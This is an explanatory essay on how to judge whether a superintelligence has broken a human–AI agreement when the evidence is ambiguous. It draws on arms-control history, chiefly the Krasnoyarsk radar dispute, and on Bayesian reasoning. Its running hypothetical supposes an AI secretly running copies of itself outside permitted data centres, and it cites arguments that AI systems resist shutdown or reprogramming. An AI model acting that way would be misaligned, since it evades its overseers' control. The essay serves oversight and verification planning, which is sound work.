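# Deciding Whether a Superintelligence Has Broken an Agreement When the Evidence Is Ambiguous

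## The decision and why it is hard

A human–AI agreement would be a set of terms that people and an AI system both commit to keep and that offers something to each side. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. None exists today, so working out how to tell whether one has broken an agreement is planning ahead. A breach is conduct that violates a term, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The decision is hard when people see something that might be a breach and the evidence does not settle the matter. A wrong accusation could wreck the agreement or start a conflict, any response will have drawbacks, and waiting for proof may let the damage become permanent.

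Suppose an AI system has agreed not to run copies of itself outside a list of data centres, in return for a fixed amount of computing power. One night, an unlisted data centre draws far more electricity than its owner can explain.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), the most developed proposal for agreements of this general kind, argues that letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue over harms would make humans safer. On their account, an AI company today may switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the company's, so the system has reason to resist. Each side's best move, whatever the other does, is to disable or destroy the other, although both would do better at peace. Many small trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure, would make peace worth more than victory. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib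 and Goldstein point out that corporations and nation-states already hold such rights. Courts today would not enforce a contract with an AI system. Even after the reform, Salib and Goldstein would not rely on a pact in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to sue. They also set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni, 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*). Their proposal therefore does not extend to an agreement with a superintelligence.

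### Four acts that people run together

Four separate acts come between the electricity reading and any consequence. First, someone detects a sign. Next, a judge, who may be one person, a committee or a government, weighs the sign and reaches a finding, which is a conclusion about whether a breach occurred, with a stated degree of confidence. The judge may then make a declaration by telling the accused party the finding, formally or in public. Finally, the injured party chooses a response, anything from asking a question to ending the agreement or using force.

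Officials who argued about arms treaties often talked as if the first act settled the other three. The game theorist Barry O'Neill called this "detection-talk". O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objected that words like "catching" and "detecting" suggest that evidence gives a plain yes or no, when it usually comes in degrees. These words also leave out false alarms. A government that made accusations on any evidence at all would never miss a violation, but the treaty would collapse because of accusations against parties that had kept it. O'Neill also used "ambiguity" for doubt about what to believe, which affects the finding, and "ambivalence" for doubt about what to do, which affects the response. A judge can have either kind of doubt without the other.

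Whether an ambiguous sign is judged a violation depends heavily on who is judging. *Technology and politics*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on how governments check compliance with arms treaties, describes how American intelligence staff in the 1970s screened out doubtful Soviet activities and so confirmed the official belief that Moscow was essentially complying. Under President Reagan, the same bureaucracy interpreted such activities in a hostile way and reported widespread cheating. SIPRI takes this as support for the view that the ideas of the people at the top bias the whole chain below them.

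A government that finds a violation may not declare it. Until 1978, American officials refused to admit that they photographed Soviet territory from satellites, so they could hardly have published the pictures behind an accusation. A government that does declare a violation must still choose a response. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* studies four historical cases, one of them the dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. For each case, it examines which of a long list of responses governments considered: doing nothing, accommodating the violator, negotiating a new agreement, diplomatic pressure, breaking some other limit in return, economic sanctions, or military measures up to the use of force.

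### Three ways to fail

A judge who must either accuse or stay silent can make two kinds of error. One is a false accusation, as when a shop manager dismisses a cashier over a short till, then learns that a colleague had miscounted the float. The other is a missed breach, as when a homeowner notices that the builder's invoices list more timber than the roof seems to hold, but accepts his explanation and keeps paying for timber that never arrives.

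Another way to fail is to reach the correct finding too late. A family suspects that a neighbour's digging is undermining their shared wall. They hire a surveyor, who measures carefully for three weeks and confirms the suspicion the day after the wall falls down. His finding comes after the response window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a breach and the moment when no response can undo its effects.

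If the people watching the unlisted data centre accuse on slight evidence, they will miss fewer breaches but make more false accusations. Requiring strong evidence has the opposite effect. Gathering more evidence can reduce both errors, but it uses up the time available to respond, and nobody knows how long that would be with a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein's objection to a mutual non-destruction pact describes the extreme case, in which the injured party no longer exists when the finding is made.

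### Four doubts inside "ambiguous evidence"

O'Neill used "ambiguity" to mean only doubt about the facts, not vague treaty language. "Ambiguous evidence" ordinarily covers both and more. SIPRI sorted what governments had called violations into six kinds, and its examples show at least four different doubts.

One question is whether the act happened at all. The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using "yellow rain", an alleged toxic weapon, in Indochina and Afghanistan. SIPRI considered this a strong candidate for an accusation made when no violation had occurred. Roberts (2001) recalls in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that the failure to back up the charge led many American allies to conclude that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. At the data centre, the question is whether a copy of the AI system is running there or a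 cooling plant has failed.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for a violation. In 1975 it emerged that CIA researchers had hidden samples of biological toxins after President Nixon ordered the destruction of all such stocks to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The violation was American, but it defied the president's order. SIPRI advises against public accusations in such cases, because governments dislike admitting to insubordination and will protect the culprits when they might otherwise have corrected the fault quietly. Responsibility is harder to establish with AI systems. Mohseni treats "the AI" as a population that includes copies and variants of the same model, and one variant might break a term that the others keep. A human thief might also have carried a copy to the data centre.

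Sometimes everyone agrees on what was done and who did it, but not on what a term of the agreement means. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 missile although the United States had unilaterally declared that it counted as "heavy" and broke the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms. Satellite photographs could not settle the dispute, since both governments knew the missile existed. A later clause allowed missile telemetry, the radio data sent back during a test flight, to be encrypted except where encryption impeded verification, but the negotiators never specified when it did. Similarly, better monitoring of a superintelligence would not settle whether an encrypted backup that nobody runs counts as a "copy".

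The remaining doubt is about why a government acted and how much the act matters. SIPRI notes that a government may cross a line to gain a military advantage, to press its own reading of an unclear provision, or to test how much the other side can detect. Critics of arms control sometimes thought the whole inquiry was beside the point. Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming dismissed much of the American debate over Soviet violations as quibbling over legal trivia, and said the real issue was the state of the American military after two decades of treaties.

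Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, as reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) gives treaty lawyers a partial test of a breach's importance. It defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the ...". A material breach entitles the other side to suspend or end the treaty. The test depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a slight violation of an essential provision qualifies. Article 60 also lets states write their own rules on breach into a treaty. The Convention applies only to written agreements between states, so a human–AI agreement would have to adopt the definition to use it. It would help if the drafters also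 listed the essential terms by name. That list would surely include the limit on copies but probably not the deadline for filing a monthly report.

If a judge is 70 per cent sure of a breach, that figure is of little use unless the judge also explains the remaining doubt. Further monitoring can help if the doubt is about what happened or who did it, but the parties can settle a dispute over the meaning of a word only by talking or by having agreed beforehand on someone to interpret it.

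### Iklé's question

Most of these examples come from arms control because parties to an arms treaty are in much the same position as parties to a human–AI agreement would be. No court can force them to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union took their complaints to a joint commission, which Roberts says one American secretary of defense described as a carpet for sweeping violations under. The last resort for the big multilateral treaties is the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can veto any action against themselves. Each party also has to judge the other from outside, with satellites and antennas, while the other keeps legitimate secrets. Finally, responding to a violation hurts the responder. Roberts's example is Russian biological weapons, which the United States was never going to answer by rebuilding the arsenal it had given up in 1969.

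The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND memorandum, that the risk of detection does not deter a potential violator who expects to gain more from the breach than he will lose from its consequences. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took the argument to a wider public in *After Detection—What?* (1961), a *Foreign Affairs* article. He wrote there that a violator may hope to discourage the other side's reaction, get round it, or simply absorb it.

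He expected little from the milder reactions. People around the world forget violations quickly, and the injured government may not want to upset its long-term plans over a breach that is already complete. Economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than bold ones, and he doubted they would work without military backing.

Those military measures came in two kinds. Restorative measures return the military balance to where it would have stood without the agreement. Iklé thought they deterred poorly because the violator sees them as "heads you lose, tails we're even", meaning that he wins if nobody reacts and is back where he started if somebody does.

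Simple arithmetic supports him. Let *g* be the violator's gain if nobody reacts, and *p* the chance that the injured party both detects the breach and acts on it. If the reaction only restores the balance, the violator's expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) × *g*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1. If the reaction also imposes a loss *L*, the expected gain becomes negative only when *L* is larger than *g* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. Suppose the injured party detects nine breaches in ten but acts on only three in ten of those it detects. Then *p* is 0.27 and *L* must be about 2.7 times *g*. With perfect detection, *L* would still have to be about 2.3 times *g*. If the injured party instead kept its imperfect detection but acted on nine in ten of the breaches it detected, *L* would only have to be about a quarter of *g*.

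Iklé wanted reactions that went beyond restoration. He argued that a detected breach should change the injured country's view of the violator's intentions, end its reliance on negotiated limits, and prompt new military spending that could leave the violator worse off than before he cheated. Because carrying out this threat would also hurt the injured country, Iklé said it must visibly be willing to make a "double sacrifice" by accepting a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms race.

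Opponents of arms control have quoted Iklé's question as though it had no answer, and as proof that treaties between enemies are useless. Roberts thinks this misreads Iklé, who set out and weighed actual measures. Forty years later, Roberts found far more institutions and sanctions available than Iklé had foreseen, but few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without regime change.

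Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about AI systems for a different reason. They argue that legal duties backed by punishment would hardly deter an AI system today because it already expects its owner to shut it down. It has nothing more to lose, so *L* in the arithmetic is close to zero. Contracts and property would give such a system something that a penalty could take away. That remedy assumes that humans could still enforce the penalty, but Mohseni's model assumes that the penalties humans can impose shrink, relative to what the AI can produce, as the AI becomes more capable.

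## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

American officials spent six years debating Iklé's question as it applied to a single half-built radar in Siberia. Most concluded early that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty. They disagreed about what the radar was for, and more sharply about whether to call the violation a material breach. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation, and the United States has declassified much of its internal argument, so we can compare what officials believed at each date with what proved to be true.

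### What the treaty allowed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was designed to leave both superpowers open to attack, because a government that cannot stop a retaliatory strike has good reason not to fire first. By the 1980s the treaty allowed each side one defended site with at most 100 interceptors and banned both from building a defence of their whole territory.

Interceptors are of little use without large radars that detect warheads at long range, and those radars take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed large radars only where they would do little for a nationwide defence, so that a government that began one anywhere else would give the other side years of notice.

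Article VI, in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, barred new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can warn of an attack, but it is badly placed to track warheads down to the cities and missile bases behind it. A radar deep inland could do both. Gelb (1985) explained in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* that inland radars used to track warheads and guide missiles could become the basis of a territorial defence.

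A second rule covered phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces it as Agreed Statement F. The rule limited a radar's "potential", which is its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, to three million. An antenna of 1,000 square metres would reach that limit at an average of only 3 kilowatts. Larger radars were legal where other parts of the treaty allowed them, and they were legal anywhere, facing any direction, if their purpose was to track objects in outer space or to check compliance with arms treaties.

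That exemption caused much of the trouble because it depended on a radar's purpose, and a large radar can serve several. The American Pave Paws early-warning radars, for example, also tracked satellites. A photograph could prove where a radar stood and which way it faced, but the owner could still say it was for tracking satellites. Article VI also used the word "deploy", which left room to argue about whether it covered an unfinished radar.

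### Three explanations of one building

The National Photographic Interpretation Center, in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), reported that its analysts identified the radar in July 1983. They found a transmitter building and a larger receiver building 840 metres apart, near the town of Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk. Antenna modules already covered about three quarters of the transmitter's face. The analysts compared the site with similar Soviet radars at Pechora and Sary-Shagan and estimated that work had been going on for two to two and a half years. The treaty's drafters had counted on long notice, and the Americans had already lost that much of it. The analysts thought the outside could be complete by 1986, which turned out to be right.

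Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The analysts thought it was for early warning of missile attack. Some American officials suspected it was for "battle management", which means tracking incoming warheads so that interceptors can hit them. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Feature | If for tracking satellites | If for early warning | If for directing interceptors | What observers saw |
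|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Anywhere | On the border, for the longest warning | Inland, near whatever it defends | 760 km inland, near missile bases, with no interceptors close by |
| Direction | Wherever useful orbits pass | Across a gap in existing coverage | Towards approaching missiles | North-east, across a gap in coverage |
| Antenna tilt | Several faces, from 20° to 80° | 20° | 25° or 30°, as around Moscow | 20° |
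| Protection | None needed | None needed | Hardening against nuclear blast | None |
| Frequency | No clear prediction | Low is good enough | Higher, to cope with nuclear blackout | Unmeasured, because the radar was not yet transmitting |

The tilt of the radar's face was the hardest feature to reconcile with the Soviet explanation that it was for tracking satellites. Older Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined faces tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to follow an object across the sky. The new radar used only 20 degrees, the same angle as the early-warning radars at Pechora, Lyaki and Sary-Shagan. It also faced across the part of the horizon that Soviet early-warning radars did not cover, which would have been an odd coincidence if it was built to track satellites. Still, the explanation had some defenders. British officials had asked for the American data, and at the end of January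 1985 they sent back a preliminary report that called space tracking "plausible" and battle management "unlikely". Some American analysts thought the site might suit orbits that the Soviet Union planned to use.

Everything about the radar except its location was consistent with early warning. Senior American officials said that a radar so far inland would lose about 6 of the 22 minutes of warning before a submarine-launched missile landed. Several analysts told Gelb that the uncovered sector lay towards the northern Pacific, and that Moscow had earlier built two radar stations on the tundra there but could not maintain them. So the builders moved inland, near the Trans-Siberian railway, and hoped to pass the new radar off as a space tracker.

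Those who suspected battle management drew the opposite conclusion from the missing minutes. In 1988 twenty senators wrote to Reagan that the sacrifice of warning time, together with the radar's high power and its location near missile bases, suggested a radar for fighting a missile battle. The photographs supported them less, since they showed no interceptors nearby and no hardening. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, had told Congress that such radars were vulnerable to direct attack and to "nuclear blackout", the disturbance that nuclear explosions cause in the upper atmosphere. Blackout is worst at low frequencies, so a radar meant to work through a nuclear attack should have used a higher one. The suspicious officials replied that the radar could pass its data to other radars closer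 to interceptors, and that the builders could add hardening later. This was possible, but the same kind of reply could excuse any missing feature, which made the battle-management theory very hard to refute.

An early-warning radar 760 kilometres from the border was a violation whether or not it would ever guide an interceptor. Gelb found that even the British and American doubters thought the radar was most likely for early warning, so their argument was about how much the violation mattered. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told him that senior officials were unanimous about the violation and that experts differed only over battle management.

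### From "almost certainly" to "clear"

Reagan first reported the radar to Congress on 23 January 1984. His report found that the radar "almost certainly constitutes a violation" because of its siting, orientation and capability (Reagan Library, 1984). The same report called some other Soviet acts plain violations and others "probable" or "likely" ones, so its finding on the radar was one step below certainty. Two months later Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called the radar an apparently isolated event that the two governments could settle by negotiation.

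A year later the US government dropped the adverb. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret presidential directive, uses the words "constitutes a violation", and the public letter of 1 February 1985 in the Reagan Library (1985) states that the Soviet Union "has violated the ABM Treaty". The directive gives two reasons for greater confidence: building had continued, and the Soviet side had offered no credible alternative explanation. The first is weak, because a government building a lawful space-tracking radar would also have carried on. The second is better, because Soviet officials had had a year and a half to offer something more convincing, such as a reason for that tilt. The stronger wording may have been correct, but it came just after the British report and six weeks before Gelb published the doubts.

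In his March report to Congress, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) took a firmer position, calling the radar a "clear violation" and claiming "conclusive evidence". The report attached those words to a narrow claim, that the radar was primarily for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles. It remained cautious about interceptors, saying that radars of this type had an "inherent capability" to contribute to battle management, depending on location and orientation, and that Soviet activities as a whole suggested Moscow "may be preparing" a national defence. Congress did not need the larger claim to act. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February for a resolution that called on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, and in May the House voted 416 to 0 to recognise the violation.

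By August 1988 a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) was calling the radar a "significant violation of a central element of the ABM treaty". Up to 1987 the changes in wording had mostly expressed rising certainty, but this one expressed the seriousness of the violation and came close to the legal definition of a material breach. American officials had already declared a violation loudly and often. They still had to decide whether to call it a "material breach", which would change their legal position.

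### The visit and the halt

On 5 September 1987 three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spent four hours at the site with staff and two outside scientists. They were the first Westerners to visit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*, they took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and brought back samples of the concrete. They judged the building shoddy, at least two years from completion, and unlikely ever to be usable for missile defence. They found no hardening. They announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time".

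The visitors had good evidence that the radar was not for battle management, but almost none against the official charge. The State Department's spokesman, Charles Redman, replied that the new information did not change the conclusion, and warned against relying on one visit made when the Soviet government wanted good publicity. In December, Reagan (1987) repeated in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* that the location and orientation remained unlawful whatever the quality of the construction. He was right, because poor concrete had no bearing on where the treaty allowed a radar to stand. The phrase "at this time" shows that the visitors were relying on the radar being unfinished, an argument that American officials would use among themselves the next summer.

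Seven weeks after the visit, on 23 October, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he was stopping construction for one year. Satellites could not easily confirm this because, according to Reagan's December report, the remaining work was indoors. The report also said that some activity at the site continued. By the following July, however, American intelligence was telling the White House that no serious work was going on and that nobody had repaired the previous year's weather damage.

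### Forty-three minutes on 6 July 1988

The treaty required a joint review every five years, and the next one was due by 2 October 1988. Reagan's advisers met in the White House Situation Room to decide whether to use the review to declare a material breach. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record that Colin Powell, the national security adviser, separated the question of whether there were sufficient grounds from the question of whether, if there were, the President should make the declaration.

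Powell had already sent Reagan a paper with the arguments (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). The Defense Department, the CIA director, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the President's science adviser thought the case was complete. All the agencies agreed that the limits on large radars were essential to the treaty because their slow construction gives warning, and construction had already used up much of that warning. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviet halt to a burglar climbing back out of a window, since the crime was complete once he was inside.

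The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed that the radar was already a material breach. General Robert Herres, who spoke for the Chiefs, said there could be no material breach until the radar began operating, because nobody would know its characteristics before then. He called it a structure that "someday could house a radar". Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, said the State Department's own legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, took the same view. Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead based his argument on the halt in construction.

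Herres's reading of the treaty was weak. If the breach began only when the radar was switched on, the rule would lose its value, which was to give notice during the years of building. His military argument was stronger. He said that one radar added little to the Soviet ability to "break out" of the treaty by quickly deploying a national defence, and that the Soviets could break out without it. Whether that matters depends on the definition of material breach. Powell's paper quoted both the Vienna Convention and the American Law Institute, whose stricter test requires a "significant violation" of an essential provision. Under that test, the Chiefs' doubts about the radar's military importance carried some weight.

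Much of the meeting was about the second question. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted to declare first and choose a response afterwards. He said that if this President would not act, no future President would, and that verification without compliance was worthless. Treasury Secretary James Baker thought silence would look weak. Ambassador Edward Rowny argued that the United States could suspend part of the treaty without leaving it. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation, believed that the threat of a declaration would give him leverage at the review.

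Their opponents concentrated on how foreign governments and Congress would interpret a declaration. Kampelman said "material breach" were "magic words" that signalled an intention to withdraw, which almost nobody in the room wanted. A declaration now would also be hard to explain, because the only recent changes at the site had been toward what the United States wanted. Paul Nitze, the veteran negotiator, saw no practical benefit. He argued that the Soviets would use the Vienna Convention's procedures to delay matters for years, that allies would react badly, and that the United States could already respond in proportion without using the phrase. Whitehead noted that if either side abandoned the treaty, the Soviets were better placed to deploy defences quickly.

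A declaration also risked provoking a counter-charge, whatever its merits. William Webster, the CIA director, expected Moscow to respond by accusing the United States of violating the treaty with its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Neither site is on the periphery of American territory, and the United States was modernising both with phased arrays. The treaty restricted only radars deployed "in the future", so the strength of the accusation depended largely on whether a rebuilt radar counted as a new one. Herres feared that the Soviets would tear down their own radar and then demand that the Americans tear down theirs. Nobody in the meeting said the counter-charge was correct.

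Webster said he had no policy comment, but he also gave the meeting the explanation that has held up best. He said the Soviets needed to fill a gap in their coverage and could not put the radar on the periphery because "it's all wasteland up there". He added that they had made matters worse by calling it a space-tracking radar. He still considered it a material breach, so in his account an ordinary motive did not rule out a serious violation.

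Some advisers also had other aims. William Graham, the science adviser, told the meeting that he would be glad to see the treaty go because it held back American research on missile defence more than Soviet research. Webster predicted that Moscow would call any declaration a pretext for escaping the treaty to make room for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. Graham's remarks show that, for at least one adviser, this would have been partly true. Meese first insisted that the matter was not political, but later said it was "not a legal issue; it's a political issue".

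Near the end of the meeting, the budget director, James Miller, asked how likely the Soviets were to take the radar down if the President made the declaration. The discussion then turned to Sofaer's legal opinion, and the minutes contain no answer to Miller's question.

Within days, the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988) reported that the key agencies had split 3 to 2, with the majority recommending the accusation.

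### The staff's two tests

The National Security Council staff had to make a recommendation. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* set aside the long list of pros and cons and applied two tests. The first was whether the President could reasonably explain and justify a declaration in the circumstances of that moment. The second was whether making it then would strengthen or undermine his policy on compliance.

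They thought a declaration failed both. Reporters would ask what had triggered it, and nothing about the radar had changed except that work had slowed. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs might have to tell Congress that the Chiefs had not recommended one and did not consider the radar militarily significant in its current state. Someone would then ask how the United States planned to respond to the breach, but the government had no response ready, and few advisers wanted to suspend or end the treaty. Officials would end up listing what they did not plan to do, which would make the declaration look empty.

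The staff recommended a warning instead. The delegation would tell the Soviets that the United States reserved its rights and might have to consider a charge of material breach, while the Pentagon worked out possible responses. Some of the staff believed the chance to declare a breach under favourable conditions would shrink with time, and they conceded in the memorandum that choosing a warning might foreclose the option. They were also uneasy that their reasoning relied so heavily on their view of political realities, which several senior advisers saw differently.

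Both tests concerned the consequences of announcing a material breach, not whether the radar was one. The staff had separated the finding from the declaration, while Carlucci and Meese treated the declaration as following from the finding. I think the staff had the better position, with one reservation. The argument that "nothing has changed" gets stronger every year a violation stands uncorrected, so a violator who simply stops work can make any later declaration look arbitrary.

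Shultz, who was travelling in Asia, sent Reagan a message that a declaration would be "bad policy and bad politics". Powell forwarded it with a memorandum from Graham arguing the opposite. Reagan approved the staff's plan in early August. He would not declare a material breach before or during the review, and he left open what he would do afterwards.

### Geneva, and the clock running out

The review opened on 24 August. Over lunch that day Viktor Karpov, who headed arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, privately conceded to Burns that the radar was in the wrong place, more than a year before any public admission. The messages in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conference show him proposing several compromises. He suggested that the Soviets might fit baffles that limited the beam to space tracking and let Americans inspect the result. They might even destroy the radar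 if a joint statement expressed mutual satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. By 30 August he had no authority to offer destruction. He reported that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it, and suggested that the two countries run the radar together to watch deep space.

Burns rejected all of it. Leaving the buildings standing would not restore the lead time that the treaty was meant to provide, because the Soviets could return the radar to its original use much faster than they could build a new one. This was consistent with the argument the American case had always rested on. The Soviets also complained about a new radar at Vardø in Norway, saying its emissions resembled those of American missile-defence radars. Officials in Washington had to find out what it was.

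The conference ended on 31 August without agreement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the American delegation said that it would "have to consider declaring" a material breach and that no new strategic arms treaty was possible while the radar stood. It added that slowing or even completely freezing construction would not be enough.

The Pentagon then delivered its study of possible responses. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci* reported eleven options, from keeping old missile submarines in service to deploying a limited American missile defence. All had drawbacks and little military value, and most needed money that Congress was unlikely to provide. Carlucci advised building on Reagan's existing refusal to conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until the Soviets corrected the violation. The attached paper also advised that a proportionate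 response did not require a declaration of material breach, even if the response would otherwise break the ABM Treaty. Carlucci had argued hardest for a declaration in July, but his own department's study now suggested that the United States could do most of what it might want to do without one.

In December, Reagan (1988) told Congress that the radar would "continue to raise the issues of material breach" until the Soviets resolved it. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that a decision was again needed, but by then the option had faded, as some staff members had expected. A second State Department note quotes the entry: "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach.'"

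### Why the radar was there, and why it came down

In 1989 the Soviet government acknowledged the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, according to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The admission settled the argument over space tracking but did not by itself explain why anyone had chosen such a damaging site.

The best-supported explanation for the radar's location is money and terrain. In 1985 Gelb's analysts had blamed the cost and difficulty of maintaining stations on the tundra, and Webster did much the same in 1988. Soviet officials' private remarks to the Americans are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Karpov said that the money already spent made it hard for Moscow to give the building up. When an American asked the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, who had been so dumb as to build the radar there, he answered that it had not happened on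 his watch. Neither man defended the site as good strategy. The explanation is also supported by Russia's decision to build a new early-warning radar near Yeniseysk after 2002, when the ABM Treaty no longer restricted where it could put one. Bellingcat's *Russian Radars Started Active Combat Duty in 2014* (2015) puts the new radar less than 100 kilometres from the old site, facing the north-eastern boundary.

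If this is right, the American government was correct about the violation, and correct to keep rejecting the space-tracking story when British officials found it plausible. Its critics were correct that the radar was unlikely to be for battle management. The lost six minutes were a real oddity, but the senators who took them as proof of battle management were wrong. A cheap and careless decision can look sinister to an opponent who assumes that every choice was made for military advantage. Still, saving money did not make the decision innocent. Reagan's reports accused the Soviets of planning a violation while they negotiated a new agreement, and an honest mistake would not have needed a false explanation for six years.

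American restraint may have helped bring the radar down, but it consisted only of Reagan not calling the radar a "material breach". His government had called it a violation every year since 1984, and both houses of Congress had backed that finding by huge margins. The accusations alone did not stop construction, which continued for more than three years after the first report. Nor was restraint enough to produce an agreement in Geneva.

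The Soviet wish for a new treaty explains more. Before the July meeting, Soviet officials had already hinted to Reagan and Shultz that they might remove the radar as part of a START agreement, and in Geneva Karpov kept returning to the state of relations and the future of the ABM Treaty. Washington could refuse Gorbachev the treaty he wanted, and Carlucci's department, after examining every military response it could think of, ranked that refusal above them all. But Washington was already refusing throughout the Geneva talks, and Karpov still went home without authority to offer the radar's destruction, so something else must have changed in Moscow during the following year. It is a reasonable guess that the balance shifted between Gorbachev's reformers and the faction Karpov described.

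American restraint probably made it easier for Moscow to give up the radar. Had Reagan declared a material breach in July 1988, Moscow might have seen it, as Kampelman predicted, as the first American step out of the ABM Treaty. A government that expects its opponent to leave has less reason to give up an expensive radar for a new agreement. Supporters of a declaration could fairly answer that the threat of one helped, since Karpov plainly wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

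Reagan could leave the question open because the radar was still three to four years from operating. If it had been three weeks away, Carlucci's argument for acting first and working out the response later would have been much harder to reject.

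## Testing the evidence against innocent explanations

When American officials compared three possible purposes for the Krasnoyarsk radar, they were partly following a method that works for any ambiguous sign. An investigator lists everything that could have produced the sign, including innocent causes, and estimates how probable the sign would be under each explanation. The investigator then combines these estimates with how likely a breach seemed before the sign appeared. The last step is to look for a mistake that could have distorted all the evidence in the same direction. People often skip this step, and skipping it led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of nuclear tests that were probably lawful.

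### What a sign is worth

The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. Let *B* stand for a breach, *C* for compliance and *E* for the evidence. P(*B* | *E*) means the probability of a breach given the evidence, and P(*E* | *B*) means the probability of the evidence given a breach. The chance that a breach and the evidence occur together equals P(*B* | *E*) × P(*E*), and it also equals P(*E* | *B*) × P(*B*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*E*) gives:

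P(*B* | *E*) = P(*E* | *B*) × P(*B*) / P(*E*)

The same reasoning gives an equation for compliance, with *C* in place of *B*. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(*E*), which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

P(*B* | *E*) / P(*C* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *B*) / P(*E* | *C*)] × [P(*B*) / P(*C*)]

The fraction on the left is the odds of a breach after seeing the evidence, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a breach than if there was none.

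The unlisted data centre draws more electricity than its owner can explain. Suppose that before learning this, the judge thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the AI system was secretly running a copy of itself there. A hidden copy would produce a reading like this 90 per cent of the time, but a data centre with no copy would also produce one 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives new odds of 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent.

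Among 10,000 such data centres, 100 would hold a hidden copy, and 90 of those would show the sign. Of the 9,900 without a copy, 495 would show it too. So only 90 of the 585 data centres showing the sign, or about 15%, would hold a hidden copy. Many people expect a much higher figure because the sign appears in nine breaches out of ten.

The 5 per cent figure combines several innocent explanations, and a judge can learn more by testing them separately. Suppose that 2 percentage points come from failures of the cooling plant and 3 from customers whose work the owner forgot to record. An engineer can inspect the cooling plant at little cost. If it is working, the only innocent cases left are the 3 per cent with forgotten customers, so the likelihood ratio rises to about 29 and the probability of a breach to about 23 per cent. If the plant has failed, the failure accounts for the electricity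 whether or not a copy is running, so the reading is almost no evidence of a breach and the probability falls back to about 1 per cent. Either result changes the probability substantially, whereas another week of meter readings might not change it at all.

The list of innocent explanations will never be complete, so the judge should reserve some probability for causes nobody has thought of. If there is 1 chance in 200 that the meter has a fault that would always produce this reading, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 200. A judge who began with a 1 per cent probability of a breach would then reach at most about 67 per cent.

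Two judges can agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach different findings. One who started at 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent would end at about 89 per cent after the same reading. This is a legitimate reason for disagreement, and it helps explain how American officials in the 1970s and 1980s could look at similar Soviet activities and reach opposite conclusions. But a judge who starts out suspicious should not also interpret each doubtful reading as hostile because he distrusts the accused, since that counts his suspicion twice. With a superintelligence, the starting figure would be mostly guesswork, because there would be no record of earlier agreements to consult. It would therefore be sensible to publish the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own starting odds.

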